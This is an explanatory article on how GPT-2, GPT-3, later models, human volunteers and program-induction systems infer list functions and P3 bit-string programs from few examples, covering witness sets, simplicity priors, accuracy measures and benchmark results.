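# How language models trained on natural language handle list and bit-string tasks

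## What are list-function and bit-string tasks?

List functions and short bit-string programs are small puzzles that researchers use to study how people and machines learn rules from examples. The solver sees a few inputs with their outputs, and then has to produce the output for a new input without being told the rule. For example, the list [9, 2] might become [9, 9, 2, 2], or the string 0 might become 011. Cognitive scientists have given list functions to people, and researchers who study teaching built the bit-string programs. Both groups have since tried their puzzles on language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT.

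### Language models and few-shot prompting

A language model is a program that predicts text. It takes in text split into tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a run of digits, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers in its formulas. The version of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) tested in *Think Big, Teach Small* (Jaimovitch-López, Castellano-Falcón et al., 2021) has 774 million parameters. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters on a very large body of text so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. In symbols, training lowers the average of −log p(next token | all the tokens before it). To write an answer, the model picks a token based on its predictions, adds it to the text, and predicts again from the longer text.

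A string like 00000 may reach a model as one token or as several, depending on how its developers chose to split text. So "print the first character" isn't quite the same task for a model as for a person, who sees five separate zeros.

A language model's predictions come partly from its training text and partly from the text in front of it. Jaimovitch-López and colleagues illustrate this with two unfinished phrases. After "twinkle twinkle little", the likely next word is "star" because the phrase comes from a song, and they call this kind of pattern extrinsic. After "on off on off on", the likely next word is "off" because the sequence itself contains the pattern, which they call intrinsic. The two kinds of pattern can conflict. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 successor to GPT-2, could usually complete a sentence that named four of the five daughters of Mary's father, where the missing name is Mary.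 But when the four names were Ba, Baba, Bababa and Babababa, it continued with Bababababa. List functions and bit-string programs rely almost entirely on intrinsic patterns.

Researchers usually present such a puzzle to a language model through few-shot prompting, in which the input contains a few worked examples followed by a new case for the model to complete. Jaimovitch-López and colleagues used a bare layout for GPT-3. One line read "Input: 0" and the next "Output: 0", followed by "Input: 00000" and a final "Output:" with nothing after it. They took whatever the model wrote next as its answer. The model gets no further training, so the prompt is its only source of information about this particular rule.

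If a model trained only on prose could do this, it would mean that practice at predicting ordinary sentences can produce a general ability to pick up small procedures, without anyone designing that ability in. It would also bear on an old question about where a preference for simple explanations comes from, since without some such preference a few examples can't single out any rule at all. (Models described as trained on natural language often saw some code and plenty of numbers too, which complicates things.)

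### List functions

A list function is a rule that turns one list of numbers into another. Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues (2024), in *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans*, introduce the idea with a rule they call F:

- [1, 3, 9, 7] → [1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, 7, 7]
- [6, 9, 2, 8, 0, 5] → [6, 6, 9, 9, 2, 2, 8, 8, 0, 0, 5, 5]
- [9, 2] → [9, 9, 2, 2]

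Most readers will have guessed that F writes each element twice, in order. Written as a program, F is recursive, which means that it calls itself. If the list is empty, F returns it. Otherwise, F writes the first element twice and then calls itself on the rest of the list. Given [9, 2], F writes 9, 9 and calls itself on [2], then writes 2, 2 and calls itself on the empty list, where it stops.

Their other rule, G, is nastier:

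- [7, 9, 0, 2, 6, 8, 3, 4, 6] → [0, 9, 7, 4, 6, 3]
- [1, 7, 8, 2, 5, 6, 1] → [8, 7, 1, 4, 5, 1]
- [6, 7, 1, 3, 2, 0, 8, 9, 4, 5] → [1, 7, 6, 4, 2, 8]

The output always has six elements, however long the input is, and its fourth element is always 4. The other five come from fixed places in the input. The output is the input's third, second and first elements, then the number 4, then the input's fifth and seventh elements. As a program, G takes the first seven elements, deletes the sixth, overwrites the fourth with a 4, and swaps the first and third. On the middle example, these steps give [1, 7, 8, 2, 5, 6, 1], then [1, 7, 8, 2, 5, 1], then [1, 7, 8, 4, 5, 1], then [8, 7, 1, 4, 5, 1].

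Nothing in G repeats, and it is easy to carry out by hand, yet people find F far easier to discover. So a program's length and sophistication don't fully determine how hard it is to learn. *The child as hacker* (Rule, 2020), the doctoral thesis that brought list functions into psychology as a test domain, found that the length of a rule's description does predict how well people learn it. The predictions were much better when Rule also accounted for the kind of thinking a rule requires, such as counting, handling separate cases or recursion, and for how hard each part of the rule is to infer from the examples.

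The List Functions dataset contains 250 such rules, which Rule and colleagues wrote by hand to cover a wide range of difficulty. Easy rules include "keep only the last element" and "the list 5, 2", which returns that list for every input. Others reverse the list, sum it, sort it, or count from its smallest element up to its largest. One repeats each element as many times as its tens digit. Most rules involve inserting, removing or moving elements, and few need mathematics beyond counting and basic arithmetic. Rule and colleagues point out that many resemble everyday tasks, such as filtering out junk mail or alphabetising names.

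Lists in the dataset have between 0 and 15 elements. In 84 of the rules the numbers run from 0 to 9, and in the rest they go up to 99. Rule and colleagues generated a million candidate sets of eleven input-output pairs for each rule and kept the set that scored best on variety, with different lengths, different elements, many distinct outputs, and few cases where the output equals the input. The examples therefore give a solver fairly helpful evidence.

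Researchers studying language models often split the dataset into three subsets. Zhu, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models can Learn Rules*, describe these as simple operations on numbers from 0 to 9, simple operations on numbers from 0 to 99, and difficult operations on numbers from 0 to 99. They used 32 pairs per rule, 16 for learning and 16 for testing. Their percentages are consistent with subsets of 80, 20 and 150 rules, which would make the difficult subset by far the largest.

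### The P3 language

The bit-string tasks come from a tiny programming language called P3, which Telle, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2019), in *The teaching size*, describe in full. (The label is an unlucky one. Zhu and colleagues call their hard subset of list functions P3, and a set of Python puzzles goes by the same name. Neither has anything to do with the P3 language.)

A program in the P3 language works on a tape, a row of cells that each hold one of three symbols: 0, 1 or a dot. The input sits on the tape as a string of 0s and 1s, with dots in all the cells on either side. A pointer marks one cell, and it starts on the first symbol of the input. There are seven instructions:

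| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| `<` | move the pointer one cell left |
| `>` | move the pointer one cell right |
| `+` | change the symbol under the pointer to the next one in the cycle 0, 1, dot, 0 |
| `-` | change it to the previous one in that cycle |
| `o` | write the symbol under the pointer to a separate output tape |
| `[` | start a loop, or skip it if the pointer is on a dot |
| `]` | end the loop if the pointer is on a dot, otherwise go round again |

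`o+oo` is one of the programs that Jaimovitch-López and colleagues gave to people and models. It has no loop and the pointer never moves, so only the first cell matters. Here it runs on an input that starts with 0, one that starts with 1, and the empty string, where the pointer begins on a dot.

| Step | Input 01011 | Input 100 | Empty input |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | pointer on 0 | pointer on 1 | pointer on a dot |
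| `o` | writes 0 | writes 1 | writes nothing |
| `+` | 0 becomes 1 | 1 becomes a dot | dot becomes 0 |
| `o` | writes 1 | writes nothing | writes 0 |
| `o` | writes 1 | writes nothing | writes 0 |
| output | 011 | 1 | 00 |

The literature is slightly inconsistent about the empty string. According to Telle and colleagues, a program halts as soon as it tries to output a dot, so `o+oo` would stop at its first instruction and print nothing for the empty string. Jaimovitch-López and colleagues list the output as 00, which is right only if the program skips the dot and continues, as in the table. The two conventions give the same output for inputs that start with 0 or 1.

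The P3 language is small but Turing-complete, so it can express any computation that a computer can carry out, given enough tape and time. It inherits this property from P″, which Corrado Böhm published in 1964. As a result, there is no general way to tell in advance whether a P3 program will ever stop, so Telle and colleagues cut every program off after 2,000 steps. The number of possible instruction sequences also grows quickly with length, from 2,401 with four instructions to about 5.8 million with eight, though many of these are useless because they have unmatched brackets or produce no output.

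The language's power comes from its brackets, which form loops, and so does most of its difficulty. Without a loop, a program of four instructions takes at most four steps, whatever the input. Telle and colleagues' worked example, `>[o>]<[<]>o`, moves the first symbol of the string to the end, so 10010 becomes 00101. The pointer steps past the first symbol, and the first loop prints everything from there to the end of the input. The pointer then backs up, the second loop moves it left until it passes the front of the string, and the last two instructions step onto the first symbol and print it. Not counting brackets, an input of n symbols takes 3n + 2 steps, which is 17 for a string of five and 152 for a string of fifty. A solver has to infer from the examples that something repeats and when it stops, then continue the repetition for as long as the input requires. The networks behind GPT-2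 and GPT-3 contain no loops, and GPT-3 did better on programs without loops.

### Finding a rule and applying it

Rule induction is working out a rule from examples, and rule application is carrying out a known rule correctly on a given input. G is hard to induce but trivial to apply. "Sum the elements" is easier to induce, since three examples are usually enough to identify it, but harder to apply, since it is easy to make a mistake when adding eight two-digit numbers in one's head.

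Plain few-shot prompting doesn't separate inferring a rule from applying it, because the model produces only a final output. A wrong answer may come from inferring the wrong rule or from making a mistake in applying the right one, and a right answer doesn't prove that the model inferred the right rule. Jaimovitch-López and colleagues asked their human participants to explain each rule in words, and note that an explanation can be wrong when the predictions are right, or right when the predictions are wrong.

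Unlike in application, the examples in induction never force a unique answer. The single example 0 → 011 fits `o+oo`, but anyone thinking in English would guess "always print 011", which also fits. In the P3 language, no instruction writes a chosen symbol directly, so a program that always prints 011 has to step left onto a dot to start from a known symbol. The program `<+o+oo` does this in six instructions, while `o+oo` has four. A learner who prefers short programs in the P3 language will therefore settle on `o+oo` from that one example. This makes the example a witness set, the smallest set of examples that picks out the intended program for such a learner. A learner with English habits will not settle on `o+oo`, because how simple a program seems depends on the language used to describe it.

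### What it means to generalise

Reproducing the worked examples proves little, since a lookup table could reproduce them too. The interesting cases go beyond the examples in different ways.

The mildest test uses a new input of the same kind, such as F applied to [4, 8, 4]. Almost every study of these tasks includes it.

Length generalisation is getting the rule right on inputs longer than those in the examples. Jaimovitch-López and colleagues tested this almost incidentally. Their simplest program, `o`, prints the first symbol of the input, and they first taught it with one example, 0 → 0. The test inputs were 00000, 11100, 00111, 11010 and 0010, all four or five symbols long. "Copy the input" also fits the example but fails every test. When they added two examples, both six symbols long, the same five tests no longer measured length generalisation, because the examples were now longer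 than the test inputs.

A solver might also meet unfamiliar symbols. Someone who has learned F from numbers can immediately apply it to a list of names or coloured squares. The List Functions dataset tests this only a little, by including a few rules, such as reversal, once with the numbers 0 to 9 and again with numbers up to 99. How familiar a symbol is to a language model depends on how often, and in what contexts, it appeared in the training text.

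The most demanding case is a new kind of rule, as when a system that has practised repeating and deleting list elements has to sort a list. This case is also the hardest to test in a language model, because researchers must first establish that the training text contained no rules of that kind. Rule and colleagues worried that their public dataset might have been in the training text of the models they considered, so they generated new input-output pairs as a check. New pairs for the same rules guard against memorised answers, but they don't show whether the training text included the rules.

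### Counting right answers

Nearly all the studies score by exact match, which counts an answer as right only if every symbol is right. If the correct output of G is [0, 9, 7, 4, 6, 3], an answer of [0, 9, 7, 4, 6, 8] gets no credit. Rule and colleagues scored their human participants the same way, and counted typing errors as mistakes.

Raw accuracy is the share of individual test inputs that a solver answers correctly. Task accuracy is the share of rules for which it answers every test input correctly. Suppose a solver faces `o` and `o+oo` with the five test inputs that Jaimovitch-López and colleagues used for each. It gets all five right on `o`. On `o+oo` it always prints 011, which is correct for 01011, 0101 and 0010 but wrong for 100 and 1. Its raw accuracy is 80%, because eight of its ten answers are right, and its task accuracy is 50%, because it got every answer right on only one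 of the two rules. If it had printed 0111 instead for one of the strings that start with 0, that answer would have failed the exact-match test, lowering raw accuracy to 70% and leaving task accuracy at 50%.

Raw accuracy thus gives credit for wrong rules that sometimes agree with the right one. Task accuracy, on the other hand, penalizes occasional mistakes too heavily. A solver that knows every rule but errs at random on one input in twenty would get all 16 of Zhu and colleagues' test inputs right for only about 44% of the rules. Zhu and colleagues' averages are unweighted means of the three subsets' percentages, so the 20 rules in the middle subset count as much as the 150 in the hard one.

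Rule and colleagues use another strict measure for human learners, who see the correct answer after every attempt. They count a person as having acquired a rule on a given trial if the person answers that trial and all later ones correctly.

Lucky guesses matter much more for bit strings than for lists. Rule and colleagues put the chance of guessing a list correctly on a single trial at about 1 in 10^30. For the program `o`, the answer is always a single 0 or 1 unless the input is empty, so a random choice between the two is right half the time.

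## Can a language model infer a bit-string program from a few examples?

GPT-3 could usually infer programs of one or two instructions from about six examples, but it usually failed on longer ones. Jaimovitch-López and colleagues found this in a 2021 study that tested GPT-2, four sizes of GPT-3, 30 people and two program induction systems on programs in the P3 language. Program induction systems search a space of explicit programs for one that fits the examples. The models are old now, but the study's method of choosing examples is still unusual. The first few examples of each program are its witness set, so a model that fails on them either doesn't favour short P3 programs or can't find or carry out the right one.

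### Teaching with as little as possible

Machine teaching is the inverse of machine learning, in that a teacher starts with a rule and looks for the examples that will convey it to a learner most efficiently. The traditional measure of efficiency, the teaching dimension, is the smallest number of examples needed. Telle and colleagues objected that a single example can be very long, so they proposed the teaching size, which is the total length of the examples. In their experiments they measured length by counting symbols, so 0 → 011 has size 4.

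Write S for a set of examples, and Φ(S) for the shortest program that reproduces all of them. If several programs are equally short, Φ(S) is the one that comes first in a fixed alphabetical order of the instructions. Then:

teaching size of a rule c = the smallest size of any S for which Φ(S) computes c

The S that achieves this minimum is the witness set for c.

Sometimes one example isn't enough to identify a program, however long the example is. The program `>[o>]<[<]>o` moves the first symbol of a string to the end. If the teacher's only example starts with 0, the shorter program `>[o>]+o` also fits, because it prints everything after the first symbol and then always adds a 0. If the example starts with 1, `>[o>]-o` fits because it always adds a 1. Two examples with different first symbols, such as 0100 → 1000 and 10010 → 00101, are needed to rule out both shorter programs.

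Telle and colleagues found the shortest program for each of the 17,252 usable sets of examples with at most seven symbols. The resulting "teaching book" paired 5,062 different programs with their witness sets, the examples that identify them. One example was enough for 663 of the programs, most needed two or three, and 147 needed four. The witness set was usually smaller than the program it identified, so sending the examples would often take less data than sending the program.

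### The simplicity prior

Φ is an all-or-nothing learner, since it takes the shortest program and ignores the rest. A more gradual version gives every program a weight that halves with each added bit of length, and then drops the programs that contradict the examples. If ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits, the probability of p after seeing the examples S is:

P(p | S) = 2^(−ℓ(p)) · fits(p, S) / Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)) · fits(q, S)

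Here fits(p, S) is 1 if p reproduces every example and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over all programs q, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose each P3 instruction takes three bits. That gives eight codes, seven for the instructions and one to mark the end of a program. Then `o+oo` takes 15 bits, and `<+o+oo`, which always prints 011, takes 21. After the example 0 → 011, the shorter program has 2^6 = 64 times the weight of the longer one. A second example, 10 → 1, rules out the longer program.

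In this scheme, examples can only rule out programs. They don't change the relative weights of the remaining programs, so when there are very few examples, the prior largely determines which program is inferred. This is why the study began with witness sets. Its question was whether training on ordinary text had given language models something like this prior, which it describes as having "distilled" Occam's razor.

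### One program in three batches

Jaimovitch-López and colleagues picked eight programs at random from the teaching book, one of each length from one to eight instructions. Every learner predicted the outputs for the same five test inputs three times, first after seeing the witness set, then after two more examples, and finally after another three.

The two-instruction program `>o` prints the second character of its input. The table shows the program's six examples, from Jaimovitch-López and colleagues' supplement, and whether they fit each of four rules that a person might think of.

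| Batch | Example | Print the second character | Print the opposite of the first | Print the last character | Always print 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witness set | 10 → 0 | fits | fits | fits | fits |
| First addition | 01000 → 1 | fits | fits | fails | fails |
| First addition | 01010 → 1 | fits | fits | fails | fails |
| Second addition | 1011 → 0 | fits | fits | fails | fits |
| Second addition | 00 → 0 | fits | fails | fits | fits |
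| Second addition | 001 → 0 | fits | fails | fails | fits |

The single example 10 → 0 is enough for the ideal learner to identify the program. Another two-instruction program, `-o`, also fits the example, because it turns the 1 into a 0 and prints it. The learner rejects it only because `>` comes before `-` in the alphabetical order, which no human or language model could be expected to know.

The wrong rule "print the opposite of the first character" fits the first three examples and is about as short in English as the correct rule. The test inputs were 01011, 0101, 0010, 100 and 1. The input 1 has no second character, so its correct output is empty and the study left it out of the scores. The wrong rule gets three of the other four right, so a learner could score 75% on this program after three examples without having found the correct rule.

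### People, GPT and two search programs

The human participants were unpaid volunteers aged 18 to 54. They made all 120 predictions and explained each rule after its last batch.

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages. The largest GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, according to *Comparing Learning Systems with Machine Teaching*, a set of slides by Ferri (2021), who co-authored the study. Jaimovitch-López and colleagues treat both as models of natural language, though GPT-3's training text was presumably not all prose, since it was already known to write code from descriptions. Because of that ability, they also asked GPT-3 for its explanations as Python code. They ran GPT-3 at temperature 0, where the model always takes its most probable next token, and at temperature 1, where it samples tokens according to their probabilities.

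MagicHaskeller, one of the two program induction systems, searches exhaustively through possible Haskell programs, with a strong bias toward simple ones, and builds them from a library of ready-made functions. The study used the first program MagicHaskeller returned. Louise, the other system, learns sets of logical rules in the language Prolog, including recursive ones. It often finds many solutions, so the study used the most common answer among them.

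The study dropped every test item whose correct output was empty. People tend to leave an answer blank when they don't know it, and the processing of GPT's output could turn nonsense into a blank, so these blanks would have been marked correct. The table gives each learner's raw accuracy, averaged over four difficulty levels of two programs each.

| Learner | Witness set | Two more examples | Five more examples |
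|---|---|---|---|
| Largest GPT-3, temperature 0 | 31% | 48% | 58% |
| Louise | 26% | 41% | 51% |
| People | 20% | 38% | 50% |
| GPT-2, most common of 40 answers | 22% | 38% | 46% |
| MagicHaskeller | 0% | 25% | 25% |

The largest GPT-3 at temperature 0 beat every other kind of learner in every batch, although some other GPT-3 settings did better in the first two batches. Its lead came mostly from the two simplest programs, where it scored 80% from the witness sets alone and people scored 38%. On programs with three or four instructions, people scored 54% after all the examples and GPT-3 scored 47%. MagicHaskeller scored 100% on the two simplest programs once it had the extra examples, and 0% on the other six.

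Jaimovitch-López and colleagues also checked whether the learners succeeded and failed on the same items. The largest GPT-3 and one version of Louise came closest to the human pattern.

### Three hundred programs

Eight programs is a small sample, so the researchers also ran GPT-3 on 300 programs, without human participants. These are the results for the largest model at temperature 0.

| Examples | 1–2 instructions (5 programs) | 3–4 (47) | 5–6 (98) | 7–8 (150) | Average of the four levels |
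|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witness set | 37% | 20% | 7% | 10% | 18.4% |
| Two more | 47% | 39% | 19% | 19% | 30.9% |
| Five more | 75% | 47% | 30% | 22% | 43.4% |

Averaged over the three batches, accuracy fell from 53% on the simplest programs to 17% on the longest. The figures in the last column overstate the model's accuracy because they give the group of five simplest programs the same weight as the group of 150 hardest. Weighting every program equally gives averages of about 11%, 23% and 29%.

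The supplement compares these scores with two baselines. One always repeats the most common output among the examples, and the other prints random strings, with short ones more likely. The repeating baseline scored between 2% and 7% and the random one between 3% and 4%, so GPT-3 looks far better than either. But these baselines seem too low. The five simplest programs include `o` and `>o`, and on the test items published for the original eight programs, repeating the witness set's output gets 60% right on `o` and 50% on `>o`. The repeating baseline would therefore average at least 22% on the five programs, even if it scored zero on the other three, but the reported figure is 6.7%. The larger experiment may have used different test items, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap, because the output of `o` is nearly always a single 0 or 1.

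Loops were a bigger obstacle than program length. Of the four programs with loops in the supplement, the largest GPT-3 learned only the simplest, `[o>]`, which copies its input. Even after all the examples, it got nothing right on `[oo>]`, which prints each bit twice, like the list function F. But it scored 100% on the longer `o+oooo-o`, which has no loop and prints 011110 if the input starts with 0, and 1 if it starts with 1. Exact-match scoring explains some of the difference, since doubling a five-bit string requires getting ten symbols right, while the loop-free program has only two possible outputs.

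GPT-3's explanations were close to useless. The supplement lists 120 of them, one for each prediction, with 11 marked correct. Nine of those are for `>o`, where the right answer is "return the input's second character", but GPT-3 gave that explanation for six of the eight programs. One of the six was `o`, which prints the first character. GPT-3 gave the wrong explanation for `o` five times out of five at the stage where the largest model was getting every test item for that program right. People gave correct explanations more often than GPT-3. As the programs got longer, people were correct less often, and their correct explanations got longer.

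### Was it Occam's razor?

Jaimovitch-López and colleagues cautiously concluded that larger models may have distilled "some kind of Occam's razor". Training that favours simple patterns wouldn't guarantee this. They imagine a world in which every rule produces outputs with an odd number of 1s. A model trained in that world on 1 → 1, 100 → 100 and 0111 → 0111 should not infer the simple rule "copy the input", because copying would sometimes give an even number of 1s.

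Their supplement also defines a model as having a simplicity prior for a language to the extent that its answers match those of the shortest program in that language that fits the prompt. By that definition, the first batch matters most, since later examples rule out alternatives whatever the learner's prior. GPT-3 did worst on that batch, scoring 18% on the 300 programs, or 11% if each program counts equally. If GPT-3 had a simplicity prior, it wasn't much like the one for the P3 language.

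The researchers expected some mismatch, because people and language models don't think in P3. They appeal to the invariance theorem, which says that the lengths of the shortest descriptions of anything in two suitable universal languages differ by at most a constant. The constant is roughly the length of a translator between the languages, so it hardly matters for very long programs. But an eight-instruction P3 program takes only 27 bits in the encoding above, which is probably much shorter than any translator, so the theorem gives no useful bound for programs this small.

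The most serious rival explanation is that the model copies outputs from the examples. On the eight original programs, with the published test items, a learner that ignores the input and always repeats the most common output so far would average between 30% and 38% from the witness sets, depending on how it breaks ties. The largest GPT-3, the winning model, averaged 31%, so it did no better than this learner on the batch that matters most for the prior.

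But GPT-3 did more than copy. On the two simplest programs, it scored 80% from the witness sets, while copying would score 55%. The gap widens with more examples. After all of them, GPT-3 averaged 58% across the eight programs, while copying would average between 27% and 35%. The supplement also reports results for a prompt that replaced 0 and 1 with the words "Apple" and "Banana". The largest GPT-3 did worse with this prompt on the witness sets but better after the additional examples, so what it had learned wasn't tied to familiar strings of digits.

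The longest programs provide more direct evidence of copying. In a separate experiment with 125 programs, the researchers replaced the witness sets with random examples of the same total size. GPT-3 did better with witness sets on the simplest programs (33% against 18%), as expected if it shared some of the teacher's preference for simplicity. On the longest programs it did better with random examples (16% against 5%), which the researchers attributed to repeated outputs that appeared in both the examples and the test. When they controlled for cases where the right answer had already appeared at least four times, the 16% fell to 7%.

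Luck may also have affected the results. Only 26 of the 40 test items for the eight programs have a non-empty answer, and 22 of those answers are a single digit. One program, `>-[o<]`, has just one scored item, so getting it right or wrong changes the average for its difficulty level by 50 percentage points. The learners in the middle of the table could easily have ranked differently on a different set of eight programs.

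The comparison with people is even weaker. Unpaid volunteers had to fill in a long, tedious form, and the researchers suggest that the volunteers may have performed worse than the people whose writing trained the models. The scoring also differed. The human score is an average over 30 individuals, while GPT-3 was scored on its single most probable answer (temperature 0) and GPT-2 on a vote among 40 attempts. Voting raised GPT-2's average on the witness sets from 17% to 22%, and using the most common answer among the 30 people might have raised the human score as much.

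The decline in accuracy as programs get longer still needs explaining. Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld (2024), in *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, found a similar pattern with a different kind of rule. Language models' success at learning a concept from examples had a strong negative correlation with its Boolean complexity, which is roughly the length of the shortest logical formula that defines it. They take this as a sign of a bias towards simplicity like that of humans. Such a bias would produce this pattern, but a learner with no preference for simplicity might also find long rules harder, because there is more to work out and more to get wrong. A sharper test would give a model examples that fit a short rule and a long rule equally well and see which one it followed.

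I would expect a razor to favour `[oo>]` over `o+oooo-o`, and GPT-3 did the opposite.

### Bit sequences and program priors since 2025

In newer studies, the model usually writes a program, which researchers then run to get the answers. This prevents the model from making mistakes in applying the rule. It also makes the results poor evidence about what models can learn from ordinary text, because the training data for these newer models included large amounts of code.

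In *Agentic Reverse Engineering*, Dong, Qian and colleagues (2026) built IO2CodeBench, a set of 125 tasks in which a model sees eight examples and has to write a Python function. The function must get all 15 hidden test inputs right, so the score is task accuracy, not raw accuracy as in the GPT-3 study. The easiest of the four levels has 62 tasks, many of them on bit sequences, such as shifting a sequence to the right, combining two sequences with XOR, or deciding whether the number of 1s is odd. That level also includes arithmetic and some simple physics formulas, so its scores don't measure performance on bit tasks alone.

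When asked directly, DeepSeek V3.2 solved 22 of these 62 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 23 and Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 27. With a search procedure called DIO-Agent, they solved 38, 38 and 41, respectively. DIO-Agent starts with the easiest examples and gradually adds harder ones. It asks the model for a small edit to a program, runs the edited program, shows the model where the program failed, and keeps the better versions for further editing.

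The researchers also wrote a version of Occam's razor into the prompt, instructing the model to try constants before variables and conditions before loops, and not to write lookup tables. When they removed this simplest-first ordering, DeepSeek's average across all four levels fell from 59% to 54%, but it stayed at 61% on the level with the bit sequences.

Programs that matched every visible example but failed the hidden tests were nevertheless longer on average than programs that passed. In 115 runs on tasks without images, the 36 that failed in this way averaged 834 characters, and the 73 that passed averaged 250. Many of the failed programs had grown by adding special cases. This happened in two of the 13 tasks on bits and parity, where the failed programs averaged more than 2,200 characters. A preference for short programs would therefore be useful on these tasks, whether or not the models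 have one.

Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, study the models' own priors over programs more directly, using Python functions instead of bit strings. In the formula for the simplicity prior, they replace 2^(−ℓ(p)) with the probability that a language model assigns to the program. A program with a high probability is then treated like a short one, with a probability of 1/1,024 corresponding to a length of ten bits.

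The learner also chooses its own examples. It samples many candidate programs from the model and picks the input whose output should narrow them down most. It then asks for the correct output and drops every candidate that got it wrong. It stops when one group of programs that agree on all the inputs under consideration has more than half of the remaining probability. If the right group starts with probability 1/1,024 and every answer gives at least one bit of information, the exact version needs at most ten questions. But it can still stop at a wrong program if the model gave that program more probability than the right one at the start and none of the answers contradict it.

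Tests of the method covered 1,114 functions and six open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. Starting from ten examples, Qwen2.5-32B had an accuracy of 30% when it chose its own questions and decided when to stop, and 42% with the method. Olmo3-7B's accuracy rose from 11% to 33%, while Ministral-8B's fell from 26% to 23%.

All six models were overconfident. The group of programs that a model initially favoured was correct far less often than its assigned probability implied, and this often made the search stop too early. Chan and Cotterell add that the benchmark's functions may not be the ones people would find most plausible, so the same priors might look better on rules that people would choose.

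## How do models compare with people on list functions?

On 100 rules from the List Functions dataset, people got about half of their answers right. OpenAI's Codex, a language model trained on a lot of code, learned roughly as many of these rules as a person at the 25th percentile, and two program induction systems did about as well as the typical person. A newer language model solved three-quarters of the full set of 250 rules, but the test conditions allow only an indirect comparison with people.

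### The human benchmark

Rule and colleagues recruited 498 people online to play a guessing game against a computer. Each person played ten rounds of eleven trials, and the computer picked one of the 250 rules at random for each round. On each trial, the person saw a list, typed the list they thought the rule would produce, and then saw the correct answer. Earlier trials stayed on the screen, so nobody had to remember them. Participants earned $7.50 plus one cent for every correct answer.

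The first trial of a round is a guess, because the person hasn't yet seen an example. Someone who worked out the rule from one example and then made no mistakes would usually score 10 out of 11, or 91%.

The researchers excluded 106 people who finished in under 20 minutes, gave fewer than ten correct answers, or repeated the same answer on more than 20 trials. Of the remaining people, 389 had tried at least one of the 100 rules used to compare people with machines, with about 16 people per rule. Their mean accuracy across the 100 rules was 52%, ranging from 4.2% on the hardest rule to 86.8% on the easiest. For 54% of the rules, at least half of the people who tried the rule learned it within eight trials. At least one person did so for 99% of the rules, but everyone did so for only 2%.

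Programming experience made little difference. Among the 259 people who described their background clearly, those with no experience averaged 49% and those with substantial academic or professional experience averaged 53%.

People did better in a later replication on the same 100 rules, which used a different recruitment site, paid more, and excluded only one person for lack of effort. The 157 participants averaged 64%, and at least half of the learners acquired 80% of the rules within eight trials. Programming experience mattered slightly more than in the first sample, with averages of 62% for people with none and 70% for the most experienced. A machine that matches the typical person in the first sample would fall short of the typical person in the second.

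### What people find easy

The table gives the first sample's mean accuracy on some of the rules that use the numbers 0 to 9. The last column is the length of a program for each rule in the small language that most of the competing systems used, counting every symbol and every use of a function.

| Rule | People's accuracy | Program length |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat every element twice (F) | 86% | 32 |
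| Reverse the list | 84% | 50 |
| Add up the elements | 78% | 30 |
| Keep only the third element | 67% | 12 |
| Swap the second and third elements | 66% | 32 |
| Keep only the seventh element | 52% | 20 |
| Third, second and first elements, then 4, then the fifth and seventh (G) | 39% | 62 |
| Swap the fourth and eighth elements | 30% | 122 |
| Remove the first seven elements | 24% | 16 |
| Swap the second and third if the second is larger, otherwise the first and fourth | 19% | 96 |
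| Use the first element to count along the rest, and keep the element there | 18% | 44 |

In this small language, the program for reversing a list is three times as long as the one for removing the first seven elements, yet people do far better at reversing. This is partly because the language has no built-in command for reversal, a concept people know well. But in a richer language with such a command, the two programs are about equally short, which still doesn't explain why people find reversal easier. People seem to have trouble with rules that depend on positions far along the list, because they have to count to notice the pattern.

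Rules are also hard when they involve conditions or when numbers in the list act as instructions. In the last rule of the table, the first element is a position, so the person has to stop treating it as an ordinary member of the list. The hardest of the 100 rules, at 4.2%, uses the first two elements to specify which stretch of the remaining list to return.

The choice of examples can matter as much as the rule. The rule "add each element's position to it" appears twice in the dataset. People scored 32% on the version with small numbers and 60% on the version with numbers up to 99. In the small-number version, the first example turns [4, 4, 4, 4] into [5, 6, 7, 8], and the second turns [1] into [2]. Both fit the wrong rule "count upwards from one more than the first element". The first example in the other version turns [40, 52, 40, 50] into [41, 54, 43, 54], which doesn't fit that wrong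 rule. With only about 16 people per rule, small differences between scores mean little.

### Six systems on the same trials

Rule and colleagues ran six computer systems on the 100 rules, with the same examples in the same order. Five of the systems built their programs from the same small set of building blocks: numbers, addition and subtraction, comparisons, "if", recursion, and commands for removing or adding an element at the front of a list. Given unlimited time, all five could find the same programs, so the comparison between them was mainly about speed.

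Enumerate tries programs roughly in order of length and uses the first one that fits every example so far, keeping it until it makes a wrong prediction. This is a practical version of the ideal learner behind the witness sets for the P3 language. Metagol treats the search as a logical proof, filling in templates such as "do one thing, then another" and dropping a partial program as soon as it conflicts with an example. Enumerate ran more than a million steps per trial and Metagol more than a billion, but the number of possible programs grows so quickly with length that they still couldn't reach most of the rules.

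RobustFill uses a neural network to guess programs. The researchers trained the network for three days on about 1.6 million random programs, each with examples of its inputs and outputs. Given new examples, the network writes a program one symbol at a time. It made about 10,000 attempts per trial, each from scratch, so it couldn't build on near misses. Enumerate, Metagol and RobustFill all performed no better than people at the 25th percentile.

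Fleet improves a program by repeatedly replacing a random part of it, scoring the result, and usually keeping the change if the score goes up. It sometimes accepts a worse program, which helps it escape dead ends. The score rewards short programs that fit the examples, and gives partial credit to an output that starts correctly. With 500,000 steps per trial, Fleet performed about as well as people. The only other system to do so was the researchers' own metaprogram learner.

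Codex was the only language model of the six. OpenAI built it by taking GPT-3, which was trained on hundreds of billions of tokens of internet text, and training it further on billions of lines of code from GitHub. Its result therefore doesn't show what training on natural language alone can achieve. The prompt contained four solved puzzles with five examples each, followed by the examples seen so far for the new rule. Codex then wrote the body of a Python function, which the researchers ran on the next input.

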